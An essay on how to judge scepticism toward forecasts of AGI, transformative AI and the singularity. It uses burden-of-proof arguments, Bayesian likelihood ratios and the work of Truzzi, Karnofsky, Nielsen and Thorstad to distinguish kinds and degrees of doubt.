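# What counts as reasonable scepticism toward forecasts of transformative technology

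## What does a sceptic about a technology forecast actually doubt?

A technology forecast covers what a technology will be able to do, when it will do so and what will follow. Since the 1960s a number of researchers have forecast that machines will match and then exceed human intelligence, and that society will change beyond recognition as a result. People who doubt this are usually called sceptics, but their opinions differ greatly. One sceptic thinks no machine can ever think. Another expects thinking machines, but twenty years later than the enthusiasts do. A third expects them quite soon but thinks most people's lives will go on much as before. An argument that refutes one of these sceptics may not apply to the others, so anyone judging whether a sceptic's doubt is reasonable must first know what that sceptic doubts.

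### Forecasts, scenarios and slogans

A forecast is a claim that a stated event will happen by a stated time, with a probability given or implied. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made a fairly clear one in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He noted the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years. The deadline keeps moving if people keep repeating "within thirty years", so Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. This implies a high probability that the event falls between those dates, though he gave no number, and anyone will be able to check in 2031.

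A scenario describes one way events might unfold, usually in some detail, so that people can work out what they would do. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027*, in which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues traced a path from the AI of 2025 to systems that automate AI research. Military planners routinely use scenarios to prepare for contingencies without first agreeing how likely they are. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend treating AI forecasts the same way.

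Adding detail to a forecast makes it less probable. Muehlhauser (2012), writing with Anna Salamon, declined to tell detailed stories about the future because a story made of many probable steps is itself improbable. Ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance given the ones before it, have only a 35 per cent chance of all coming true. A sceptic who points out an unlikely step in a scenario therefore shows little, unless the author offered the whole scenario as a forecast.

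A slogan lacks a specific event, a date or both. In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) announces the arrival of "the most magical age in human history". Readers cannot assign that claim a probability until someone specifies an observable event and a year.

### The large claims

A transformative technology is one that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied this standard to AI in 2016, and some later modellers have translated it into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions differ enough to make forecasts hard to grade. OpenAI's charter, for instance, refers to "most economically valuable work". Because "AGI" describes what a machine can do and "transformative" describes its effect on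 society, a machine could in principle be one without the other.

The singularity hypothesis is the stronger claim that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people. The British statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design one that surpassed itself, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

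Vinge quoted this passage and linked it to the term "singularity". The mathematician John von Neumann had already used the word for a break in human affairs caused by accelerating progress. Vinge used it to mean a point past which existing models of the world must be discarded. He expected the change to come faster than any earlier technical revolution.

The singularity hypothesis combines three claims, which the physicist Michael Nielsen separated in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* The first is that people will build computers of at least human intelligence within, say, a hundred years. The second is that those computers will rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves, and the third is that this will transform the world past recognition. Each claim presupposes the one before it. Nielsen had met intelligent people who told him with utter certainty that the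 singularity was "complete tosh", and others who were equally certain that it should be among humanity's central concerns. A listener can't tell from either verdict which of the three claims the speaker has in mind.

### Four objects of doubt

The same separation works for technology forecasts in general, with two additions, since a forecast also has a date and its author claims to be in a position to make it. A sceptic may doubt:

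- that the capability will come at all;
- that it will come by the stated date;
- that it will transform society once it exists;
- that anyone can know.

Some sceptics doubt that the forecast capability is possible at all. Vinge himself cited two early examples, the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, who argued against the possibility of thinking machines. Much of the current doubt is narrower and concerns the methods now in use. In questions reprinted in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu grants that current models have "impressive capabilities" but suggests that the laboratories may be creating "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence". The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that language models which produce text one piece at a time cannot reach human-level intelligence, because they lack a model of the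 world, sensory contact with it, and the ability to plan.

Quoting LeCun in support of Penrose would be a mistake, because LeCun doubts that language models will lead to human-level AI but still expects it to be built. Sarma and colleagues report that he said in 2024 that it "will take several years if not a decade", with a real chance of much longer. If he turned out to be wrong about language models, that would mostly change when he expects human-level AI.

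The mildest kind of doubt is about the date alone, and much of it comes from forecasters themselves. Kokotajlo moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, and around the same time the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described AGI as a decade away. Karpathy sounds like a sceptic next to the boldest laboratory forecasts, but his timeline is shorter than those in mainstream expert surveys from the 2010s.

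The political commentator Richard Hanania is the clearest example of a sceptic who doubts that AI will transform the world but accepts that it is improving quickly. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* (November 2026), he treats these as separate predictions. He thinks people who predicted very fast improvement have "clearly been correct", and he concedes that AI has repeatedly done things people claimed it never would. This progress makes him more puzzled by the apparent lack of economic effects, and he asks, "Where is the growth?" and "The job loss?"

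The distinction is sound, and some people who expect rapid progress make it too. In an interview reported in Townhall's *An AI Researcher Predicts a Jobless Future and Total Welfare Dependence* (2026), Tao Lin, who works on AI safeguards at Anthropic, expects "broadly superhuman AI" around the end of 2027 and believes that nearly everyone will eventually become unemployable. But he expects mass unemployment much later, because companies need time to adopt AI and robots have to be built. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability exists, products and workflows incorporate it, and productivity, labour markets or geopolitics measurably shift. Because these stages can be years apart, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

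The missing growth is fairly strong evidence against people who promised quick effects, but very little evidence against Lin, who would also expect few changes in employment in 2026. Electric power took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing after factories first adopted it, so we would expect a quiet early period whether a slow transformation was coming or none was. The comparison is limited because software spreads faster than electric motors did. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months.

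*From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, tries to quantify the doubt. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted that American growth will rise from 2 per cent a year to between 10 and 15 per cent. The article argues that AI can do much for manufacturing, law and banking, but that these make up only about a fifth of the economy, so even doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20 per cent. The arithmetic is right, but spread over ten years, that gain would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the present rate. Growth would be far below Amodei's prediction but still remarkable for a decade.

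The calculation also assumes that AI will have little effect on care, construction and hospitality. Lin, who expects robots to do such work eventually, would reject that assumption but could accept every later step. Part of the apparent disagreement about economics is therefore about what robots will be able to do.

A different kind of sceptic doubts that anyone can know whether or when a technology will arrive. Nobody has a track record of predicting the arrival of AGI, since it has not arrived. Sarma and colleagues also describe a deeper objection, that "when will AGI arrive?" may be a bad question. AI systems write expert-level code but fail at simple physical reasoning, and if their abilities stay that uneven, there may be no single quantity for a forecaster to track. The reviewers answer that a standard such as "every task at expert level" remains coherent however uneven the progress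 towards it. That seems right, but a coherent standard still leaves the forecaster with little idea of how close AI is to meeting it.

Vinge himself held a version of this doubt. He was willing to predict when superhuman intelligence would be created, but he thought no one could model what would happen afterwards.

A sceptic who maintains that nobody can know when AGI will come has to doubt late forecasts as well as early ones, so they can't also claim that it is at least fifty years away.

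Doubt about a technology forecast is worth arguing over when it is scientific scepticism. A scientific sceptic takes ordinary knowledge for granted and asks whether the evidence supports a particular claim, so they can explain why the kind of evidence that is enough to predict an eclipse is not enough for this forecast. Organised groups have practised this scepticism for decades, mostly on psychics, astrology and quack medicine. The philosopher Paul Kurtz and the sociologist Marcello Truzzi founded the best-known of these groups in the United States in 1976. Philosophical scepticism, by contrast, is the view that people cannot have knowledge of the world, or at least cannot show that they have it. A philosophical sceptic doubts next week's sunrise and next decade's AGI on the same grounds, and so has no particular objection to the AGI forecast.

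### Denial, suspension and a lower credence

People also doubt in different ways. They can deny a claim, suspend judgment on it, or give it a lower credence than its proponents do. A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Messer denies that humanity is going to die out. "It is not coming", he writes, and then makes a sweeping forecast of his own. The denial by Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator, is even more precise. In *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, a debate published by Liron Shapira, he expects AI to begin improving itself within a year and gives a 5 per cent chance that silicon will have replaced every human body by 2050, but he puts the probability that AI brings doom by that year at "literally zero". He accepts the capability, an early date and possibly a transformation stranger than most forecasters suggest, and rejects only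 the claim that it ends in catastrophe. He argues that many competing parties, and a market in which somebody has to pay for every data centre, will stop any one AI from taking control of the future.

The economist Noah Smith, who debated Shapira on another occasion, gave 0.1 per cent. Smith and Narayanan may be about equally unworried in practice, but evidence could raise only Smith's figure. Denying that something will happen is itself a claim about the future, and presenting that denial as mere doubt is called pseudoscepticism.

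Suspending judgment means declining to pick a side, which is different from having a credence of 0.5. Someone who says "fifty-fifty" about AGI by 2035 has committed to a forecast. Sarma and colleagues suspend judgment on the date. They endorse no forecast and advise readers to treat any specific year as tentative, but they regard the general movement of estimates towards earlier dates as a robust signal.

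A lower credence is the most informative of the three attitudes, at least when the sceptic gives a number. If a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a credence of 0.6 and a sceptic gives it 0.1, they can agree on what would count as AGI, ask why they differ, and watch the same evidence. Hanania seems closest to this attitude on transformation, though he gives no number. He asks how much longer he has to wait, which suggests he isn't certain that nothing is coming.

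### Where expert opinion stands

In their review, Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion into three archetypes. Language models drafted most of the text and the researchers checked and revised it, so the review is a better guide to what positions experts hold than to which position is right.

Scaling maximalists expect more computing power, together with AI-assisted research, to turn present methods into AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. The reviewers' example is Amodei, who predicted in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Paradigm shift advocates think that deep learning, the technique behind current systems, is a sound foundation but not enough. Some expect targeted innovations to produce AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, while others see fundamental limits and expect it in the 2050s or later. These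 advocates include LeCun and, at the more sceptical end, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Economic sceptics may agree with either group about the technology and still expect no economic transformation before the 2040s. The reviewers draw this position largely from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

These archetypes are ideal types, and real experts mix them. The scheme covers fewer of the four objects of doubt than the public argument does. Paradigm shift advocates doubt the method and therefore the date, and economic sceptics doubt that the transformation will be rapid. The scheme has no archetype for people who flatly deny that AGI can ever exist.

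The forecast dates differ widely. When the review appeared in April 2026, some leaders of AI laboratories expected AGI within one to four years. The forecast on the site Metaculus was about 2033, down from about 2070 in 2020, under criteria that set a lower bar than many definitions do. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, thirteen years earlier than a similar 2022 survey, and a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69 years between the 2023 survey's two medians are several times the gap between the laboratory leaders' dates and 2047.

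## Who has to prove what?

People usually expect whoever makes a claim to support it, a duty called the burden of proof. This rule saves a lot of work, because nobody has time to refute every undefended claim. Under it, someone who forecasts AGI by 2030 has to give reasons, while a listener who has claimed nothing doesn't.

A popular version of the burden-of-proof rule puts the burden on whoever makes the "positive" claim. Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, reject this version because anyone can reword a positive claim as a negative one. For example, "AGI will arrive by the end of 2030" can become "2031 will not begin without AGI." The burden can also rest on people who deny that something happened. Historians no longer have to show that the Nazis used the poison gas Zyklon B in the camps, and anyone who denies it must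 produce evidence. Pigliucci and Boudry place the burden on the side whose position is less plausible given what people already know.

### "Unproven" and "false"

Marcello Truzzi, who founded the American sceptics' group with Kurtz, amended the rule in "On Pseudo-Skepticism", a 1987 editorial in Zetetic Scholar. He argued that critics who call a claim false are making a claim of their own and must give evidence for it, while those who call it unproved assert nothing about the world and so have nothing to prove. He called critics who ignored this duty "pseudo-skeptics".

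Truzzi's examples came from research on telepathy and similar powers. When critics found that a subject could have cheated, they often concluded that the subject had cheated. Truzzi agreed that such a discovery usually left the experiment unconvincing, but he wanted evidence of cheating from anyone who alleged it. The same goes for tests of AI. If a sceptic shows that a test's questions may have leaked into a model's training data, a high score counts for less, but the sceptic hasn't shown that the questions did leak or that the model can't do the work.

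Truzzi thought proponents made the opposite mistake. The criminologist Cesare Lombroso defended the medium Eusapia Palladino by saying that wigs don't disprove the existence of real hair. Likewise, a forecaster can correctly say that the failed AI predictions of the 1960s don't prove today's predictions wrong, but that is no reason to believe today's predictions.

Anyone may say "AGI by 2030 is unproven" without offering evidence. But "AGI by 2030 will not happen" is a forecast with an implied probability close to 1, and a person who makes it should give reasons, such as an obstacle that a few years of research can't remove. Good reasons may be easy to find. For example, a person who denies that AGI will arrive next week needs little argument.

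Truzzi's amendment fits forecasts less well than it fits telepathy. A scientist who thought telepathy unproved could go on using established psychology, which didn't depend on it. But every forecast about 2030 is unproven in 2026, including the forecast that 2030 will be much like today, so being unproven can't count against only one of them. In another article in the same issue of Zetetic Scholar, Truzzi let his agnostic go further, writing that science gives unproved claims "low priority and low probability". Giving a claim low probability is a judgment about the world, whereas giving it low priority is only a decision about how to spend one's time. Someone whose credence in AGI by 2030 is 0.02 is 98 per cent sure that it won't come by then and should be able to say why. Sceptics often make this judgment without noticing when they go from "you haven't shown it" to "so it probably won't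 happen".

Some denials need a good deal of evidence. Truzzi mentioned critics who explained a UFO sighting as a giant ball of plasma, which would itself be remarkable. Penrose's argument against thinking machines similarly depends on the bold claim that the brain uses physics no computer can simulate.

### Extraordinary evidence in numbers

The astronomer Carl Sagan made the maxim "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" famous in a television broadcast of December 1980. *Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?* traces it to Truzzi, who had published a version in 1978, and from him back to the French astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a credence when evidence comes in, gives the maxim a precise meaning:

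posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a credence of 1 per cent means odds of 1 to 99. The prior odds are the odds before taking new evidence into account, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

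Suppose a sceptic gives AGI by 2035 a prior of 1 per cent. An AI system then completes a difficult research project unaided, which the sceptic judges 20 times as probable if AGI is coming by 2035 as if it isn't. The odds rise from 1:99 to 20:99, or about 17 per cent. The sceptic has raised their estimate considerably but still thinks AGI by 2035 is unlikely. To reach 50 per cent, they would have needed a likelihood ratio of 99 rather than 20, or 999 if their prior had been one in a thousand.

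A ratio of 20 is high for one piece of evidence. *The Bayesian audit* (2026) estimates a ratio of only about 3 for a psychology experiment on whether subtle cues can change how fast people walk. The experiment's result just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. A reader who had given the effect a 10 per cent chance beforehand should have raised that to 25 per cent.

Several weaker pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case. Suppose a sceptic gives a forecast odds of 1 to 99, or 1 per cent, and then sees three independent pieces of evidence, each five times as likely if the forecast is right as if it is wrong. Together they multiply the odds by 125, which raises them to 125 to 99, or about 56 per cent.

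The items have to be independent in the sense that, once we know whether the claim is true, learning one item doesn't help us predict the others. Suppose the three items are forecasts by researchers who all relied on the same graph of computing power. If the graph is wrong, all three forecasts are wrong. The second and third forecasts therefore add nothing, so the right multiplier is 5 and the sceptic should end at about 5 per cent instead of 56. If the items overlap only partly, the answer falls between these two figures. For example, if the second item has a multiplier of only 2 once the sceptic has counted the first, and the third only 1.5, the product is 15 and the answer is about 13 per cent.

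This kind of overlap is common in arguments about AI, since the leaders of rival laboratories read the same results and often know each other. It also weakens the case for doubt, because ten articles that cite one disappointing study of AI and productivity should count as roughly one study.

The next table gives the credence that three people should end with, depending on where they began and how strong the evidence was.

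| Credence before | Likelihood ratio 5 | Likelihood ratio 20 | Likelihood ratio 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 11% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 56% |
| 10% | 36% | 69% | 93% |

Two people can agree entirely about the evidence while one expects AGI and the other all but dismisses it, because they started with different views of how plausible it was. *Acceptance of anomalous research findings* gives a medical example in which two treatments do equally well in essentially identical trials, but a doctor may be right to accept one and regard the other as unproven because it was less plausible to begin with.

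If a prior is low enough, ordinary evidence hardly matters. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* discusses an illustrative prior of one in a hundred quintillion for powers such as telepathy. A statistically significant experiment can improve those odds at most twentyfold, to about one in five quintillion. Whether anyone could defend a prior anywhere near that low for AI depends on what we can learn from past cases.

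### What makes a claim extraordinary?

In *On the Extraordinary* (1978), Truzzi distinguished what surprises us from what conflicts with accepted theory. Scientists should ask for more evidence of telepathy than of the abominable snowman, because telepathy would force psychologists to rethink a great deal, while a new species of ape would change zoology very little. This holds even though most people find the snowman stranger.

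AGI is surprising mainly because it sounds like science fiction. No accepted theory in physics or neuroscience implies that a machine can't match people at intellectual work. But a forecast that AI will make the world economy double every year conflicts with two centuries of growth at a few per cent a year. By Truzzi's standard, the claim about growth is more extraordinary than the claim about AGI, and a sceptic may reasonably ask for much more evidence for it.

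Truzzi also complained of guilt by association. One critic told him that telepathy was more believable than certain statistical correlations between births and the positions of planets, apparently because the correlations brought astrology to mind. People reason in much the same way when they reject AGI forecasts because some forecasters also hope to upload their minds to computers.

People with different knowledge find different things extraordinary. In *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?* (Shiffrin, Matzke and colleagues, 2021), the psychologist Richard Shiffrin describes doubting a report that honeybees can do arithmetic. A colleague who studies animal cognition then listed the evidence that bees are sensitive to number and can learn abstract concepts, which made the report less surprising. Shiffrin accepted that the claim might seem unlikely mainly to people outside the field.

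Pigliucci and Boudry would base priors on what the relevant experts agree on. This stops believers in alien visitors from choosing a high prior and then demanding that everyone else prove them wrong. But it doesn't help much with AGI, since computer scientists and economists can both claim the relevant expertise and neither group agrees even within itself. Pigliucci and Boudry suggest that where experts offer no view, the burden probably rests on whoever makes the new or interesting claim. That would be the forecaster, but this doesn't settle how much evidence the forecaster must provide.

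### Karnofsky on "that's too wild"

In his 2021 essay *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky tried to work out how much proof forecasts of transformative AI need. By transformative AI he mainly meant systems that could automate essentially all the human work of advancing science and technology. He gave this more than a 10 per cent chance by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He had at first thought such forecasts too wild to believe without very good arguments.

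Karnofsky thinks this kind of sceptical reaction usually rests on a simple comparison. If a founder says her start-up will be the next Google, we think of the huge number of start-ups that never came close. That comparison gives us a prior, so the founder has to explain why her company is different. Karnofsky therefore looked for comparisons that would make his own forecast look equally unlikely.

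Karnofsky also claimed a 15 to 30 per cent chance that this century is the most important in history. One way to assess this claim is to start by treating every century as equally likely to be the most important. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in all, so each has at most a one in a thousand chance. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below one in ten million.

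Karnofsky answered that we shouldn't treat our century as a random draw. Anyone who expects civilisation to last for billions of years must think that we live very near its beginning, when the most important events seem more likely to happen. If there is a 10 per cent chance that people will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 10,000 years, the chance that it happens in any one of those hundred centuries is about one in a thousand. He added that the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, that it can't keep growing at the present rate for more than about 80 centuries, and that people built the first programmable electronic computers less than a century ago.

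He conceded that his estimate was still about a hundred times too high for that prior. Raising a probability from one in a thousand to 15 per cent takes a likelihood ratio of about 180, and raising it to 30 per cent takes about 430. The unusual features of our time reduce this burden, but by less than their number suggests. Rapid growth, modern science and computers are far from independent because they have a common history, and most of what Karnofsky listed was already true of the late twentieth century.

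A sceptic can't simply assume that the forecast of transformative AI this century carries the same heavy burden of proof, however, because "the most important century" is a much larger claim. Karnofsky added two further steps to reach it: people would soon cease to be the main force in world events, and whatever replaced them could build a civilisation lasting billions of years. He gave each step at least a 50 per cent chance if the previous one came true. Multiplying the two-thirds chance of transformative AI this century by a half for each added step gives about 17 per cent for the larger claim. Someone who finds the added steps absurd can still expect transformative AI by 2060.

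For the arrival of AI alone, Karnofsky used a report by his own organisation, Open Philanthropy, which estimated the chance of success from only how long and how hard people had been trying. If they had been failing for thousands of years, success in the next few decades would be unlikely. But AI research began in about 1956 and investment was rising fast, so the coming decades would contain a large share of all the effort ever made. The report's best guesses for AGI were 8 per cent by 2036, 13 per cent by 2060 and 20 per cent by 2100. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 7 would raise the 2060 figure to Karnofsky's 50 per cent, and a ratio of 8 would raise the 2100 figure to his two-thirds. A forecaster could plausibly find that much evidence.

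If AI automated research, the world economy might grow by 100 per cent a year or more, far faster than at any time in the past two centuries. Karnofsky thought this was a reasonable objection, and it made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. He replied that growth has mostly accelerated over history, and that one model that extends this pattern reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. The model's author warned readers to take this result loosely, since the model can't fully account for a change as sudden as the industrial revolution. Researchers also disagree about whether the record shows steady acceleration or a few separate eras. Karnofsky's reply therefore makes it harder to rule out explosive growth as unthinkable, but gives little reason to expect it.

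Three of the essay's four lines of argument rest on reports by Open Philanthropy, as Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, told his readers. This doesn't make the reports wrong, but their authors worked together and may have shared assumptions, so a reader shouldn't treat their conclusions as independent evidence.

Karnofsky also distrusted any habit of thought that would lead people living in the most important century to conclude that they weren't. This objection is weaker than it sounds. Everyone with a lottery ticket should expect to lose, including the eventual winner, who would be at fault only for refusing to believe they had won after seeing the winning numbers. A low prior is acceptable if people could obtain evidence that would overturn it. Karnofsky's better point is that overwhelming evidence may not be available when people need it.

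Holden Karnofsky tried to shift the burden of proof to sceptics in an email that Marginal Revolution published as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022). He wrote that specific arguments for a date later than 2100 "seem reasonably close to nonexistent". Yet his own 2021 forecast gave a one in three chance that transformative AI would come after 2100 or never. A sceptic needs a specific argument only when giving transformative AI a lower probability than a reasonable prior would.

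### Does explosive growth have to earn belief?

The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, puts the burden of proof on people who expect an intelligence explosion. They predict that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by as much as ours exceeds that of mice. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater within 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad calls such claims extraordinary, meaning that they have a low prior probability. He argues that people should give them low credence until advocates offer many excellent reasons to believe them. Showing that such growth is physically possible, or that the evidence doesn't exclude it, isn't enough in his view.

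This demand is fair, and it conflicts with Karnofsky's essay less than it might seem to. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to critics of the singularity hypothesis, also separates a weak version from a strong one and defends the weak version as much better supported and nearly as worrying. Evidence that supports the weak version may be far from enough to support the strong one.

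The two sides disagree about what it would mean for past growth to continue. Thorstad points out that many things grow rapidly for a while and then slow down, so someone who predicts that growth will keep accelerating has a lot to explain. But over the last ten thousand years of economic history, the past two centuries of steady growth may be the exception. Because the two sides start from different records, each will think the other is making the extraordinary claim.

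### What the word "burden" adds

The dispute over who bears the burden of proof is therefore mostly a dispute over priors. Suppose two people see the same evidence for AGI by 2060, with a likelihood ratio of 20. If one starts from Open Philanthropy's 13 per cent and the other from 0.1 per cent, the first ends at 75 per cent and the second at 2 per cent. Neither can settle the disagreement by telling the other "the burden is on you", because they disagree about which prior to start from.

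I. J. Good, who made the classic argument for an intelligence explosion, also suggested using Bayes' theorem backwards, to find the prior that someone would need in order to hold their present view. *Reverse‐Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* describes this idea. Sceptics and forecasters can then both be asked to defend the priors their views require. For example, a sceptic who accepts a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of AGI by 2035, and still gives it a probability of less than 5 per cent, must have started below about one in 380. A forecaster who is 90 per cent sure on the same evidence must have started at about 31 per cent.

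The idea of a burden of proof is still useful when somebody has to make a decision. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, observe that a court has to reach a practical decision, whereas people in a discussion often want only to make a claim more or less believable. Two economists arguing about AGI can finish with different credences, but a minister deciding whether to fund a safety agency needs to know how much evidence is enough. That depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, which Pigliucci and Boudry call the prudential burden of proof. We want smoke alarms to go off too easily, because a false alarm does much less harm than a fire. A sceptic may be right that a forecast is improbable and still have to argue separately about how to act under uncertainty.

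The idea of a burden also gives "unproven" a more exact meaning. *Reasonable doubt and reasonable priors* proposes that a juror should acquit if enough doubt would remain from any reasonable starting point, not just her own. By that standard, even evidence with a likelihood ratio of 125 doesn't prove a forecast to everyone, because it raises a credence of 10 per cent to 93 per cent but a credence of 0.1 per cent to only 11 per cent. If both starting points were reasonable, the first person is right to believe the forecast, while the second is right to call it unproven.

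This doesn't mean a forecaster needs extraordinary evidence to get a hearing. In the exchange about honeybees, Shiffrin applied the maxim to accepting a claim, but wanted journals to be lenient about publishing it for the first time. His colleague E.-J. Wagenmakers disagreed because he expected many extraordinary claims to prove false and feared that publishing them would lead researchers into repeated fruitless work. Truzzi advised that nobody has to listen to every strange idea, but anyone who does listen should judge the arguments fairly.

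People also take on smaller burdens during an argument when they make claims of their own. An economist who says that a shortage of electricity will halt AI progress has to support that claim, even though the forecaster still has to support the forecast. The main burden can also shift from one side to the other, though usually over years. Pigliucci and Boudry give the example of climate science, where researchers once had to show that people were warming the planet and those who deny it now have to explain away the evidence. Something similar has happened with narrower claims about AI. In 2015, the burden was on anyone who said that computers would soon write working programs from requests in plain English, and today it is on anyone who denies that they can.

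## How low can a reasonable probability go?

A sceptic who starts from a low enough prior can stay unconvinced by almost any evidence, so it matters whether some priors are unreasonably low. One way to look for a lower limit is to ask how well anyone understands the steps that would lead to the event. Another is to count how often similar things have happened.

### Nielsen's three steps

In 2011, Nielsen used his division of the singularity into three claims to work out what probability a reasonable person could give it. Call the arrival of human-level computers within a hundred years A, their rapid self-improvement B, and the transformation of the world C. Since C requires B and B requires A,

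P(C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given B)

Nielsen thought a reasonable person could choose anything from 0.1 to 0.9 for each of the first two factors and from 0.2 to 0.9 for the third. Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.2 per cent, or one in 500, and multiplying the highest gives about 73 per cent. He considered both ends extreme and expected a moderate person to arrive at a probability between roughly 1 and 50 per cent.

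Nielsen ruled out more extreme probabilities because they would imply an understanding that nobody has. Someone who gives human-level AI a 1 per cent chance within a century must think they know why it will fail. That would take deep insight into how human thought works and how it differs from computing. Someone who gives it 99 per cent must be sure that no unknown obstacle lies ahead, and that civilisation won't suffer a major setback first. He also cited a 1960 experiment in which people who felt completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 per cent of the time.

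Nielsen's argument is a good reply to people who dismiss the singularity with total confidence, but it fails as a general rule, because ignorance often justifies a low probability. Because nobody knows when AGI will arrive, we should give a very low probability to it arriving in March 2071. A commenter on Nielsen's essay made a similar point, arguing that the less we know, the wider the range of defensible probabilities, perhaps from one in a billion up to almost 1. Nielsen's argument works only for claims broad enough that our ignorance leaves them open. "Human-level computers within a hundred years" is probably broad enough, since it covers any method and any date in that period.

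Another reader worried that Nielsen's approach would give a respectable probability to any strange claim, such as a teacup in orbit. Nielsen answered that it was very unlikely that a teacup had ever orbited the Earth, but that the chance was above one in a million, because astronauts carry personal belongings and one of them might have packed a teacup. He would give much lower odds to a teapot orbiting Saturn. Only a few spacecraft have gone there, engineers control their weight very tightly, and they would have noticed the extra weight of a teapot when the craft changed direction. People can reasonably give the Saturn teapot a tiny probability because they know how it would have had to get there, but nobody has comparable knowledge of why computers must fall short of human intelligence.

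A third reader called it "extremely premature" to put any probability on the singularity. Nielsen replied that people who call the singularity nonsense have already given it a very low probability, and that he wanted to see whether they could justify it. His reply answers people who deny the singularity, but not people who have suspended judgment.

### Cutting the same event into more steps

Nielsen's range depends heavily on how many steps he chose. If he had divided the singularity into five steps and allowed 0.1 to 0.9 for each, the range would have run from 0.001 per cent to 59 per cent. The lower end would have been one in 100,000 instead of one in 500, even though the facts about computers were the same.

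An anonymous commenter pressed this objection by suggesting that Nielsen could add a step between self-improvement and transformation, namely that the machines take any interest in the physical world, since they might withdraw into virtual worlds of their own. Nielsen replied that the extra step would change nothing, because the probability of the original step equals the product of its two parts. That is right as long as the parts get higher probabilities than the whole. Someone who allowed 0.2 to 0.9 for each part would get 0.04 to 0.81 for a step to which Nielsen had given 0.2 to 0.9. The commenter also worked out that if a step has a probability of at least 0.1 and consists of three equally likely parts, each part needs at least 0.46. We therefore can't give the same range to every step we feel unsure about.

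The commenter then offered a longer chain of conditions: someone had to invent the software, someone had to build powerful enough hardware, someone with both had to run the program, the law had to let the program modify itself, and its owners had to keep it running long enough to learn. Each doubt sounded modest, but Nielsen pointed out that together they implied that if people designed a working AI, there was a 99 per cent chance they would never put it into operation. He found this unbelievable, because people have hardly ever managed to keep an important technology out of use for long.

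His reply suggests a useful way to check any chain of this kind, by multiplying a few neighbouring steps and asking whether the result is believable. Nielsen had tried several other ways of dividing up the steps and couldn't get the probability of human-level AI much below 0.1 without an implausible step. But he had not spent long on it, and he conceded that a more careful model might go well below 0.1. So 0.1 is Nielsen's judgment about AI, and a sceptic with a better model could reasonably reject it.

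Another commenter asked whether one in 100 was really outlandish, or whether people just dislike extreme numbers. If they do, they will make the same error at every step, and it may be more accurate to ask them directly for the overall probability. It seems best to ask both ways, because a large gap between the two answers means that at least one of them needs another look.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

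In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, called the misuse of such chains the "multiple-stage fallacy". The entry *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6 per cent.

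By late March 2016 Trump had survived four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance that he would survive the last two, while prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, implied 75 per cent. The entry says a low estimate may have been reasonable in August 2015, since Trump surprised many people. Silver's more likely mistake was assuming that a candidate who had survived four stages would still have no better than an even chance at the fifth.

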